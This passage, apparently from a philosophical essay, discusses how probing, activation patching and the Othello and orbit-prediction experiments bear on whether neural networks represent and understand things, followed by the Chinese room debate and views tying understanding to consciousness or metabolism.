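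Harding connects the probe's score to a standard measure of information. If Z is the property and h the activations, then

```
I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)
```

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property before we look at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss, the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the right answer, can't be lower than H(Z | h). If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits. A probe that fails shows less, because a different kind of probe might succeed.

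A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this using ELMo, an early language model. Their probes had to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave each word a fixed random label, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. Nothing about English could help with this control task, so a probe could do well only by memorising each word's label.

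A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% of the real labels right, but it also got 92.8% of the random labels in the control task right. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The linear probe's success on the real labels is much better evidence about ELMo, because it was much less able to learn random ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, because "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb but always has the same label in the control task.

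More fundamentally, carrying information is weak evidence because activations can't contain more information about a property than the network's input does, and the input often contains all of it. For example, a list of Othello moves determines the board position, so a powerful enough probe could work out the position from the moves alone.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares a probe's score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well one can predict the property from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is how well one can predict it from the whole input. What matters is how much of the gap the probe recovers:

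```
share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)
```

In one experiment, Garg trained networks to combine the results of several simulated studies, then tested them on a different kind of data. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data revealed less about the property, not because the network's representation had broken down. The floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe recovered 82% of the range between them, up from 78%. Garg then applied the method to four well-known probing studies of language models, and found that some of their claims held up but that the text itself largely explained others. As Garg acknowledges, the method doesn't test whether a network uses the information.

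### Changing the state

To test whether a system uses a piece of information, we have to intervene on the system. In an example of Harding's, a language model fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", and it correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If it does this by using the information that the subject is singular, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. If the model switched to "waved" instead, the intervention would have changed its output, but not in the way the hypothesis predicts.

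The same activations may also record which words in the sentence belong together, and damaging that record could cause the same confusion between "waves" and "wave". So the intervention has to leave other information intact, which researchers can only approximate. They can check that probes trained for other properties give nearly the same readings after the intervention, and they can compare its effects with those of random changes of the same size.

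We can also replace information instead of removing it. *Activation patching*, which Geiger and colleagues give as another name for interchange interventions, copies activations from one run of the network into another. *Activation steering* adds a vector that researchers associate with some property. If a layer's activations are (0.6, 0, 1.3) and the vector for "plural" is (0.1, 0.3, −0.2), adding it twice gives (0.8, 0.6, 0.9). Patching uses values that the network produced on some input, whereas steering can create values that no input would produce.

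Both methods can show that later parts of the network respond to a state as expected given its supposed content, which a probe can't show. They are most convincing when the change is simple, because a complicated enough translation can make almost any network appear to follow a given algorithm, as the theorem on alignment maps showed.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Which moves are legal therefore depends on the colour of the discs as well as on which squares are full.

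Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves. Each square was a token, and the data didn't indicate which squares were neighbours, or that there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. When they excluded from training all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the network can't just have memorised games.

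They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares, while probes with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7% on the network's best layer. The same kind of probe misclassified roughly 26% when they applied it to an untrained network. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that because these probes were non-linear, the probes, rather than the network, might have computed the board.

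The interventions partly answer this worry. Li and colleagues took an unfinished game and adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network had never seen a game that led to one of these boards, so it couldn't have learned the legal moves for them case by case.

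Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The network mainly distinguishes the discs of the player whose turn it is from the opponent's, rather than black discs from white ones, and these swap colours at every turn. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer, compared with at most about 75% with "black", "white" and "empty". Nanda and colleagues could now flip a disc by adding a single vector at each layer, which led to 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

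The new labels suit the task because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players. The first team chose the labels that a spectator would naturally use, but the experiments supported different ones, so researchers can't simply decide what the activations stand for.

But the network doesn't always follow the usual account, described in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which it first updates its record of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had found that from about halfway through a game, the network often had the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. When few squares are empty, simpler rules may be enough. Changing the board state still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network may use more than one method at once.

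### Later tests

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, cite *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) as evidence that the result holds for other kinds of network and other training set-ups. They trained their own networks on two games at once. In one experiment, the second game was ordinary Othello with the tokens scrambled, so that the token for one square in the first game stood for a different square in the second. This is similar to McDermott's test of renaming a program's symbols, except that the network had to learn the game under both sets of names.

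The network's vectors for the two games had an average similarity of 0.03, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. After a suitable rotation in each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, while random vectors rotated to fit each other as well as possible reached only 0.68. Chawla and colleagues also fed the network an ordinary game and rotated all its activations at one layer. The network then predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled game almost perfectly, except when they rotated the last layer. So the way the network organises the board doesn't depend on which token names which square.

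In another experiment, the second game had a different rule about which trapped discs change colour, so the same moves could lead to different boards. The vectors that Chawla and colleagues found using one game worked almost as well for changing the board in the other.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They reasoned that a network that has learned about the board should use that knowledge when it learns something new. They assigned 0 or 1 at random to each board position, trained the network further on a small sample of games, and checked whether it gave the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. A transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.703, compared with 0.708 for one that had not. When two lists led to different boards, the network that had learned Othello was worse at telling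 them apart, scoring 0.624 against 0.843.

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes, but the mistaken boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks recover only enough of the board to work out the legal moves.

These findings conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Li and Nanda's groups changed an internal state and measured the effect on the task the network was trained for, while Vafa and colleagues tested what the network learned next. A network could use a record of the board to predict moves without drawing on that record when it is trained on another task. Vafa and colleagues' results do count against the stronger claim that the network has an all-purpose model of the board.

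### Predicting orbits without forces

Vafa and colleagues' main example comes from physics. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force:

```
F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²
```

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the proportion of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999.

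They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and didn't depend on distance. When they gave a model the true masses, velocities and positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

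The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which hardly affects its orbit. It may therefore be impossible to work out the whole force from the planet's positions, which in Garg's terms would mean a low ceiling. But this doesn't by itself explain why a formula would leave out the distance. More likely, the network predicts orbits without representing forces in any form it can readily use. So we can't infer what a network represents from excellent predictions alone.

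The failure may come from how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it began training with no information about which positions were close together. Even after training, its vectors captured the layout of space only roughly, and a network can't work out a force that depends on distance without a good measure of distance. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training. Given a long history of positions, their network learned to continue an ellipse, as Kepler might have done. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

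### Changing a language model's answer

Large language models are harder to study than models of Othello or planetary motion, where researchers already know the rules, but similar experiments are possible. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported several in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The researchers found a group of features inside the model (patterns of activity that they could switch on and off) that seemed to stand for Texas. When they suppressed these and activated the ones for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The sentence still mentioned Dallas, so the model seems to identify the state first and then look up its capital.

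In another experiment, the model had to write a second line that rhymed with "grab it". Features for the word "rabbit" were active before the model began the line, and it ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

The second case is easier to interpret because the features seem to be about a word, and the model produces words. The features for Texas could be about the place, or about the word "Texas" and the words that go with it. Replacing them with the features for California would make the model output "Sacramento" either way.

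Patching is weaker evidence of what a state represents when the proposed content doesn't predict a particular new answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies the internal states of two language models as they write out their reasoning. Some of these states lead to the right answer when researchers patch them in, and probes can distinguish them from the states that don't. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe might only be detecting how early a state came. To check this, the researchers also trained probes on labels shuffled among states from the same point in the reasoning. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than these controls. The successful states therefore have something in common besides their position, but we can't infer what they represent from the fact that they lead to the right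 answer.

### Recognising a mistake

The third criterion seems circular. To show that a state is wrong, we need to know what it is about, which is what we were trying to find out.

Harding treats the content as a hypothesis to be tested. She imagines a model that wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, a probe trained on other sentences should classify this word as a verb. If the researcher then changes the model's internal state so that the probe classifies the word as a noun, without disturbing anything else, the model should be more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Either prediction could fail, so the researcher hasn't assumed the answer.

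But someone could still say that the state means "verb, or noun that looks like a verb". Then the state is correct, and the mistake happens later. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again. Harding would reply that a state is wrong if it makes the rest of the system treat the word as something it isn't. The later parts of the model treat "waltzes" like a real verb, and the model reaches the wrong verdict as a result.

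This reply needs a standard for what counts as the wrong verdict. Harding gets one by stipulating the task, which she does to avoid the grounding problem, so what a state represents is relative to a task the researcher picked. We could get an observer-independent standard by using the task the network was trained on, since that is a fact about its history. But engineers often train a language model first to predict words and then to do something else, such as judge grammar, and a state might be a mistake by the standard of one task but not the other.

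The Othello network's own mistakes could provide better evidence of misrepresentation than the interventions described above, in which the experimenters made the state wrong. When Li and colleagues trained the network on games between human experts, its top prediction was illegal about 5% of the time. If it misrepresents the board in those cases, the probe should decode a board on which the predicted move would have been legal, and correcting the misrepresented square should stop the network from predicting that move. If the probe decodes the true board, the mistake must come from somewhere else.

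Not everyone thinks the third criterion is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure by themselves, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for studying beliefs. The criterion may well be unnecessary for finding representations, but a state that could never be wrong would only indicate something, in Dretske's sense, and most theories of content require more than indication.

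### What depends on the theory of content

These experiments can show that a network has an internal state that tracks something, that the network uses this state, and that the state can cause it to make errors. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the Othello network has acquired a representation of the board that affects its predictions, but warns that calling this a "world model" doesn't justify any stronger claim.

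| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the Othello board with 1.7% error (Li and colleagues) | Training put information about the board into a form that a small probe can read | Whether the network uses it |
| Changing one square changes the predicted moves (Li and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues) | The network uses the state to predict moves | Whether it uses the whole board, or only enough to find legal moves |
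| Scrambling the tokens only rotates the vectors (Chawla and colleagues) | The structure doesn't depend on what we call the squares | What the structure is about |
| The network doesn't rely on the board in new tasks (Vafa and colleagues) | It has no all-purpose model of the board | Whether it represents the board when predicting moves |
| Near-perfect orbits, but no law of gravity (Vafa and colleagues) | A network can predict well without representing the cause | Whether other training would produce such a representation, as Liu and colleagues report |
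| Replacing "Texas" with "California" produces "Sacramento" (Lindsey and colleagues) | The model uses an intermediate step | Whether the step is about a place or a word |

Whether any of this amounts to original content depends on the theory. On a causal theory, it matters where the games came from. A program generated the 20 million random games, and the nearest thing to a board was the program's record of the position, so the network's states may be about the contents of that program's memory. Experts actually played the other games, so a network trained on those could have matching states with different content, even if it passed all the same tests.

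According to teleosemantics, what the state represents depends on why training preserved it, which was that it helped to predict legal moves. Millikan would ask what had to be true for those predictions to succeed, and the answer could be the full position or only the set of legal moves. Neander would ask what the network can respond to, which is the list of moves it receives as input. Further experiments could help narrow this down, for example by changing the state to that of a different board with the same legal moves. If the next prediction stays the same but the predictions a few moves later change, the state must track more than which moves are legal now.

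Shea's view fits the evidence best. The structure of the activations matches the structure of the game, the network uses this match, and the match helps explain why the network succeeds at the task it was trained on. Conceptual role semantics also gives the state some content, because the interventions show directly what role it plays. But any other game with exactly the same structure would fit that role equally well, so a second factor would have to connect the state to Othello in particular.

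Egan and Searle could both accept all these results. Egan could say that "the board" is a good gloss on what the network computes, and Searle could say that the vectors are about a board only for the researchers who read them that way. The discovery that "mine" and "yours" work better than "black" and "white" doesn't refute Searle, because people can also be wrong about observer-dependent facts, such as what a banknote is worth. It does show that the network's behaviour constrains which readings are correct. On a theory that takes those constraints to be enough for content, the vectors can be about a board even if nobody reads them that way.

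According to teleosemantics, whether a network represents something depends partly on how the network was made. Experiments can't reveal that history, because a network that matched the trained one by pure chance, as Swampman matches Davidson, would give the same results. A supporter of teleosemantics would therefore also have to look at records of the network's training.

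## Whether having representations amounts to understanding

Suppose a language model has a state that is about Texas, the place and not just the word, and that the state would be about Texas even if nobody interpreted it. The model still might not understand anything about Texas. The frog's state may be about flies, but few people would say a frog understands what a fly is. Some philosophers think a machine with enough of the right abilities would understand. Others think it would also have to be conscious, or alive.

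### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people can tell that he didn't. Schank's program could answer questions like this because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle uses "strong AI" for the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories.

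He then imagines doing the program's job himself. He is locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. Unknown to him, the first contains background information, the second a story, and the third questions about the story. He follows rules in English for which Chinese symbols to hand back, recognising the symbols only by their shapes. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that they are about a hamburger.

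The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general version, in which the room supports the third premise:

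1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for content.
4. So programs by themselves are not enough for minds.

Searle distinguishes the Chinese room argument from his 1990 argument that nothing in physics makes a voltage a symbol. In the Chinese room argument, he assumes that the symbols exist and denies only that manipulating them gives them meaning. He doesn't need the premise that computation is observer-relative, so someone who rejects that premise still has to answer the Chinese room argument.

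Chalmers parodies the 1984 version by arguing that recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The mistake is to confuse a set of instructions with the physical process of carrying them out. This is a good objection to the wording of the premises, but it doesn't refute the thought experiment, because the man in the room does carry out the instructions.

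Many people who think machines can have original content could accept the third premise, because causal and teleosemantic theories don't derive content from a program alone. A trained network's states may be about things because of the network's history and surroundings. But if the man doesn't understand Chinese, we need to know whether anything else in the room could.

### The systems reply

One answer is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, along with the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle responds by having the man memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The man could even work outdoors, because he now contains the entire system. He still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

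The man in John Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but it doesn't follow that nobody does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve equations that enable us to catch a ball, though most of us couldn't solve those equations ourselves. Something inside the man might likewise understand Chinese although he doesn't. David Cole adds that the conversation would soon turn to questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers the man hands out wouldn't describe his own height or breakfast. If anyone understands these questions, it is someone other than him, so his failure to understand them is weak evidence that nobody does.

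Searle's better reply is that this gives us no reason to think there is a second mind. The only evidence for one is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. His weaker objection is that we could also describe his stomach as processing information, and would then have to say that it understands things too. If computation depends on causal organisation, as Chalmers argues, a stomach doesn't run a program for Chinese, however we describe it. Searle answers that we can treat food as information if we like, but he is then already assuming that computation depends on the observer.

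Some critics think the example seems convincing only because we can't picture the system properly. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare it to waving a magnet in a dark room. Nobody could wave a magnet fast enough to produce visible light, but the darkness doesn't refute the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Similarly, suppose the man ran a neural network with 100 billion weights and did one multiplication per second. If each word required one multiplication per weight, he would need over 3,000 years to produce a single word. Dennett thinks that speed is essential to intelligence. Tim Maudlin disagrees, and he seems to be right about understanding, because the existence of beings who thought a thousand times faster than we do wouldn't show that we understand nothing. But these numbers are a reason to distrust our first impression of what such a system could be like.

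The systems reply therefore blocks Searle's inference from the man to the whole, without establishing that the whole understands anything.

### The robot reply

One reply to Searle is that the system may fail to understand because it has no contact with hamburgers, so we could put the computer inside a robot that sees through a camera, walks around and eats. Searle thinks this already concedes his main point, that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He also thinks the robot doesn't help. Suppose the man is inside it, and some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the arms and legs. He doesn't know this, so to him they are just more symbols to sort.

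Fodor replied that a man shuffling paper is the wrong kind of connection between a camera and an arm, but that another kind might be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he admitted that we don't yet know which kinds are. A simpler reply is that the man's ignorance matters no more here than it did in the room. If the giant robot smashed up Tokyo while he was following his notebooks, we wouldn't charge him with the crime, because he wouldn't be the one who did it. For the same reason, we shouldn't expect him to be the one who sees the hamburger.

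The robot reply works well as a claim about content. On most of the theories discussed earlier, a state inside the robot could be about hamburgers, as the symbol G12 could be about power sockets. The man doesn't have to know this, just as no single cell in the frog has to know about flies. But Searle was asking about understanding, and this kind of content may not be enough for that.

### What a correct proof shows

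In the Chinese room thought experiment, the machine already performs perfectly, so a real machine's achievement can't refute the argument just by being impressive. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured, roughly, that if the values of a low-degree polynomial vary enough, at least one of its input variables must have a significant influence on them. The conjecture implies a limit on how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones on problems without special structure. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that its research system, which used an Anthropic model, had proved the conjecture. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*, the system found a complete proof on the third day of its run and later improved it twice.

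With enough time and paper, a man who knew nothing about polynomials could have done the system's arithmetic by hand and written out the same proof. Searle would say that neither the man nor the system understood the proof. In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room because he thought that a program able to converse like a native speaker was close to science fiction, and that we could learn nothing from imagining one. Given what AI systems can now do, that is no longer a good reason to ignore the argument.

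Achievements matter more if understanding is an ability. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea, common in philosophy, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. Someone who grasps this can handle new situations and work out what would happen if things were different. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding that a language model might have.

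| Level | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Different appearances of one thing | One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures |
| Facts | One concept with another | The model links Michael Jordan to basketball |
| Principles | Many facts under one rule | The model replaces memorised cases with a general method |

Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that reaches its highest activations only when the input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The evidence for the third level comes from *grokking*, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly begins to solve new ones. Its internal structure typically becomes simpler as it does so.

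On this account, understanding depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers themselves. Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would do as well as a person, but it wouldn't connect anything with anything else. Beckmann and Queloz add that language models also rely on shallow rules of thumb, which persist alongside the better mechanisms. So we should ask which mechanism produced a given answer, not just whether "the model" understands.

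On an account like this, the proof is evidence of understanding, but a correct proof alone doesn't settle the matter. The program Lean checked every step, and nobody thinks Lean understands the conjecture. Aaronson wrote that he considered the proof correct although he didn't fully understand it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. A mathematician quoted by Fortune (2026) suggests a stricter standard, that you understand a result if you could regenerate it yourself from the idea. We could test the system by giving it only the central idea, a special way of pairing binary inputs, and asking it to rebuild the rest. We could also ask it which step would fail if we dropped an assumption, or whether the same idea solves a related problem. The system has already done something harder than checking, since the proof needed a new inequality.

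People who hold this view can agree with Searle that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. Suppose someone passes him a note in Chinese saying that the room is on fire. He will write a sensible reply and stay in his chair. He can't translate the note or act on it, so he lacks most of what we expect of someone who understands Chinese. Unlike the man, a robot that read the note and left the building would have acted on it.

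Searle would answer that abilities are only evidence of understanding. He says the question is what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. Someone who takes understanding to be an ability replies that the ability is what we attribute, provided it has the right sort of basis. To go further, Searle has to say what a system with all the relevant abilities would lack.

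### The transduction fallacy

Lerchner agrees that a robot's sensors and motors can connect its symbols to things in the world. This is a large concession, because it solves what Lerchner calls the referential part of the grounding problem. But he denies that the symbols would mean anything *to the robot*, and he calls the assumption that they would the "transduction fallacy". He describes what happens in a robot in three stages:

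1. Sensors turn something physical, such as heat, into a voltage, and a converter turns the voltage into a number.
2. A program calculates other numbers from it.
3. Motors turn the results into movement.

The program works entirely in the second stage, where it handles only numbers. Lerchner adds that this is still true if a single neural network connects the camera to the motors without human-readable symbols. He compares the robot to a weather model that receives live measurements, which may make the model more accurate but don't turn it into the atmosphere.

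The three stages also describe us. Cells in the eye turn light into electrical signals, muscles turn other signals into movement, and the brain works in between. If working between sensors and motors were enough to deprive a system of meaning, brains would lack it too. Lerchner answers that the brain belongs to a living organism that has experiences because of its physical make-up, whereas the numbers in a chip exist only for a "mapmaker" who assigned them. So his objection to robots, as it stands, needs the premise that computation is observer-relative. If the chip's states form a computation whether or not anyone reads them, the three stages don't distinguish the robot from the organism.

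Lerchner has another argument, which might not depend on a mapmaker. A switch in a chip flips because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would flip even if the symbol it carries referred to nothing. He concludes that what the symbols refer to has no effect on what the chip does, and that any experiences the robot had would have to come from the chip's material. But a neuron also fires because its voltage crosses a threshold, and it would fire regardless of what its firing was about. A functionalist can say that content matters at a larger scale in both cases, because it helps explain why the system has parts that respond this way and why their responses usually help it get what it needs. If Lerchner accepts this explanation for the neuron but not for the chip, he has to explain why.

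The comparison with the weather doesn't decide the matter either. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a simulated chess player can beat a person at chess. We would need to know whether simulating understanding produces real understanding, as simulating a chess player produces real chess.

### Consciousness

The man in the Chinese room seems to lack an experience that native speakers have when they hear a sentence as meaningful rather than as a series of noises. Searle came to tie intentionality closely to consciousness. His "connection principle" holds that a state is genuinely mental only if it could, in principle, become conscious. Terry Horgan draws a similar lesson from the Chinese room. He holds that genuine original content comes from what it is like to be in certain states, a view called *phenomenal intentionality*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harnad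 argues that even a robot whose symbols are properly connected to the world would lack the feeling of understanding.

None of this depends on computation being observer-relative. A machine without experiences would understand nothing, even if there were an observer-independent fact about which programs it runs. But to conclude that machines understand nothing, we also need a reason to think they have no experiences. That reason could come from the claim that computation exists only for an observer, or from a theory of consciousness that doesn't involve computation.

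Dennett thinks Searle has confused the question of whether a system's states can have meaning because of how it works with the question of whether the system can be *conscious* of that meaning. The frog seems to illustrate the difference, since its state can be about a fly, and can be mistaken, whether or not the frog is conscious. Horgan could reply that if the frog isn't conscious, its state has content only in a thinner sense. That may be so, but then he accepts a kind of content that needs neither an interpreter nor an experience.

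An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the experience of understanding may not determine what someone understands. Suppose I ask you for the sum of 5 and 7. You seem to hear a question about 10 and 14, but everything else in you works as usual, and you answer "12". If understanding is the experience, you misunderstood me and got the right answer by luck. If understanding is what enables you to respond to the question properly, you understood me and had an odd experience. The second description seems at least as good as the first. Experience also isn't enough for understanding, because the man in the Chinese room is conscious of every symbol but doesn't understand them.

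Another objection is that natural selection couldn't have favoured real understanding over an imitation if a creature without consciousness could behave exactly as we do, because neither predators nor mates could tell it apart from us. But selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, even though a mechanical pump might do so equally well. Similarly, consciousness could be the way animals came to use language and avoid predators, even if something else could do the same job.

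A functionalist can also accept that understanding requires consciousness and argue that the right organisation is enough for both. Chalmers's argument about replacing parts of the brain with silicon supports this view if it works. The disagreement is then about what produces consciousness, which the Chinese room doesn't show.

### Having something at stake

*From Maps to Metabolism* argues that machines lack a life of their own. Hunger matters to an animal because the animal will die if it doesn't eat. Its body has to keep rebuilding itself, which gives it a stake in what happens. Bishop and Nasuto contrast animals with "tin-can" robots, whose parts someone else made and assembled. Such a robot may avoid obstacles and look for a charger, but on their view nothing matters to it. They think it is the same kind of thing as an imagined "zombie mouse" that seeks food and avoids predators just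 as a real mouse does but has no inner life.

They take their account of meaning partly from Mark Bickhard. A living thing is far from equilibrium, meaning roughly that it would fall apart without a constant supply of energy and materials. Bickhard thinks that to represent is to anticipate how one could interact with one's surroundings. A representation is correct if acting on it helps the organism maintain itself, and incorrect if it doesn't, so the standard of correctness doesn't come from an observer. The account partly resembles teleosemantics, but it bases the standard on the organism's present need to maintain itself rather than on its ancestors' success.

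Nasuto and colleagues grew a network of rat cortical neurons on an array of electrodes and connected it to a small mobile robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands back to its motors. The cells were alive and active, but the system showed no sign of understanding or of acting for itself. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that adding living tissue to a machine isn't enough for a mind, because the tissue is no longer part of a body that maintains itself.

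The result is a problem for anyone who thinks that neurons produce understanding wherever we put them. It doesn't show that metabolism was what was missing, though. The culture lacked a rat's body, but it also lacked the organisation of a rat's brain, so a functionalist would have predicted the same outcome. To separate the two explanations, we would need a system with the organisation of a brain but no metabolism of its own, or the reverse.

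Similar doubts apply to the more general claim that minds require life. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, reviews several replies to Seth, a neuroscientist who defends a version of that claim about consciousness. Leonard Dung points out that anyone making such an argument must identify a feature that only living things can have, then give a reason to think that consciousness requires it. Matthias Michel observes that our bodies also maintain themselves while we digest, fight infections or sleep without dreaming, so self-maintenance doesn't distinguish conscious processes from unconscious ones. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a robot could regenerate its own parts too. If it did, that ability wouldn't be exclusive to living things.

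These replies concern consciousness, but meaning raises the same difficulties. Having something at stake can't be enough for understanding, because a bacterium has something at stake and understands nothing. Bickhard's standard of correctness also seems too narrow for much of what people understand. For example, the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is correct whether or not believing it helps anyone survive.

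*From Maps to Metabolism* rejects the suggestion that a robot could acquire the missing feature piece by piece, citing a result by the mathematical biologist Aloisius Louie, who built on Robert Rosen's work. On their account, the whole system in a living thing produces and maintains each of its parts. Louie argues that a system either has this closed organisation or doesn't, and that no gradual addition of mechanical parts will produce it. If he is right, organisms differ from other mechanisms, but it doesn't follow that only organisms can understand.

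The metabolic view doesn't depend on the premise that computation is observer-relative. In reply to Kanai, Bishop and Nasuto accept that a machine's causal organisation exists without an observer, but still say that the machine has nothing at stake. They do need the premise for a stronger conclusion, that computing contributes nothing to a mind. Ron Chrisley objects that computing might be a necessary part of a larger package that is enough for consciousness. Driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, but a McLaren can still win one, and the car can contribute to the win. Bishop and Nasuto answer that all the effects come from the underlying physical processes, and that "computation" is only a description we apply to them from outside. If computation is a pattern of causes and effects that exists without us, this answer fails, and a living thing could understand partly because of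 what it computes.
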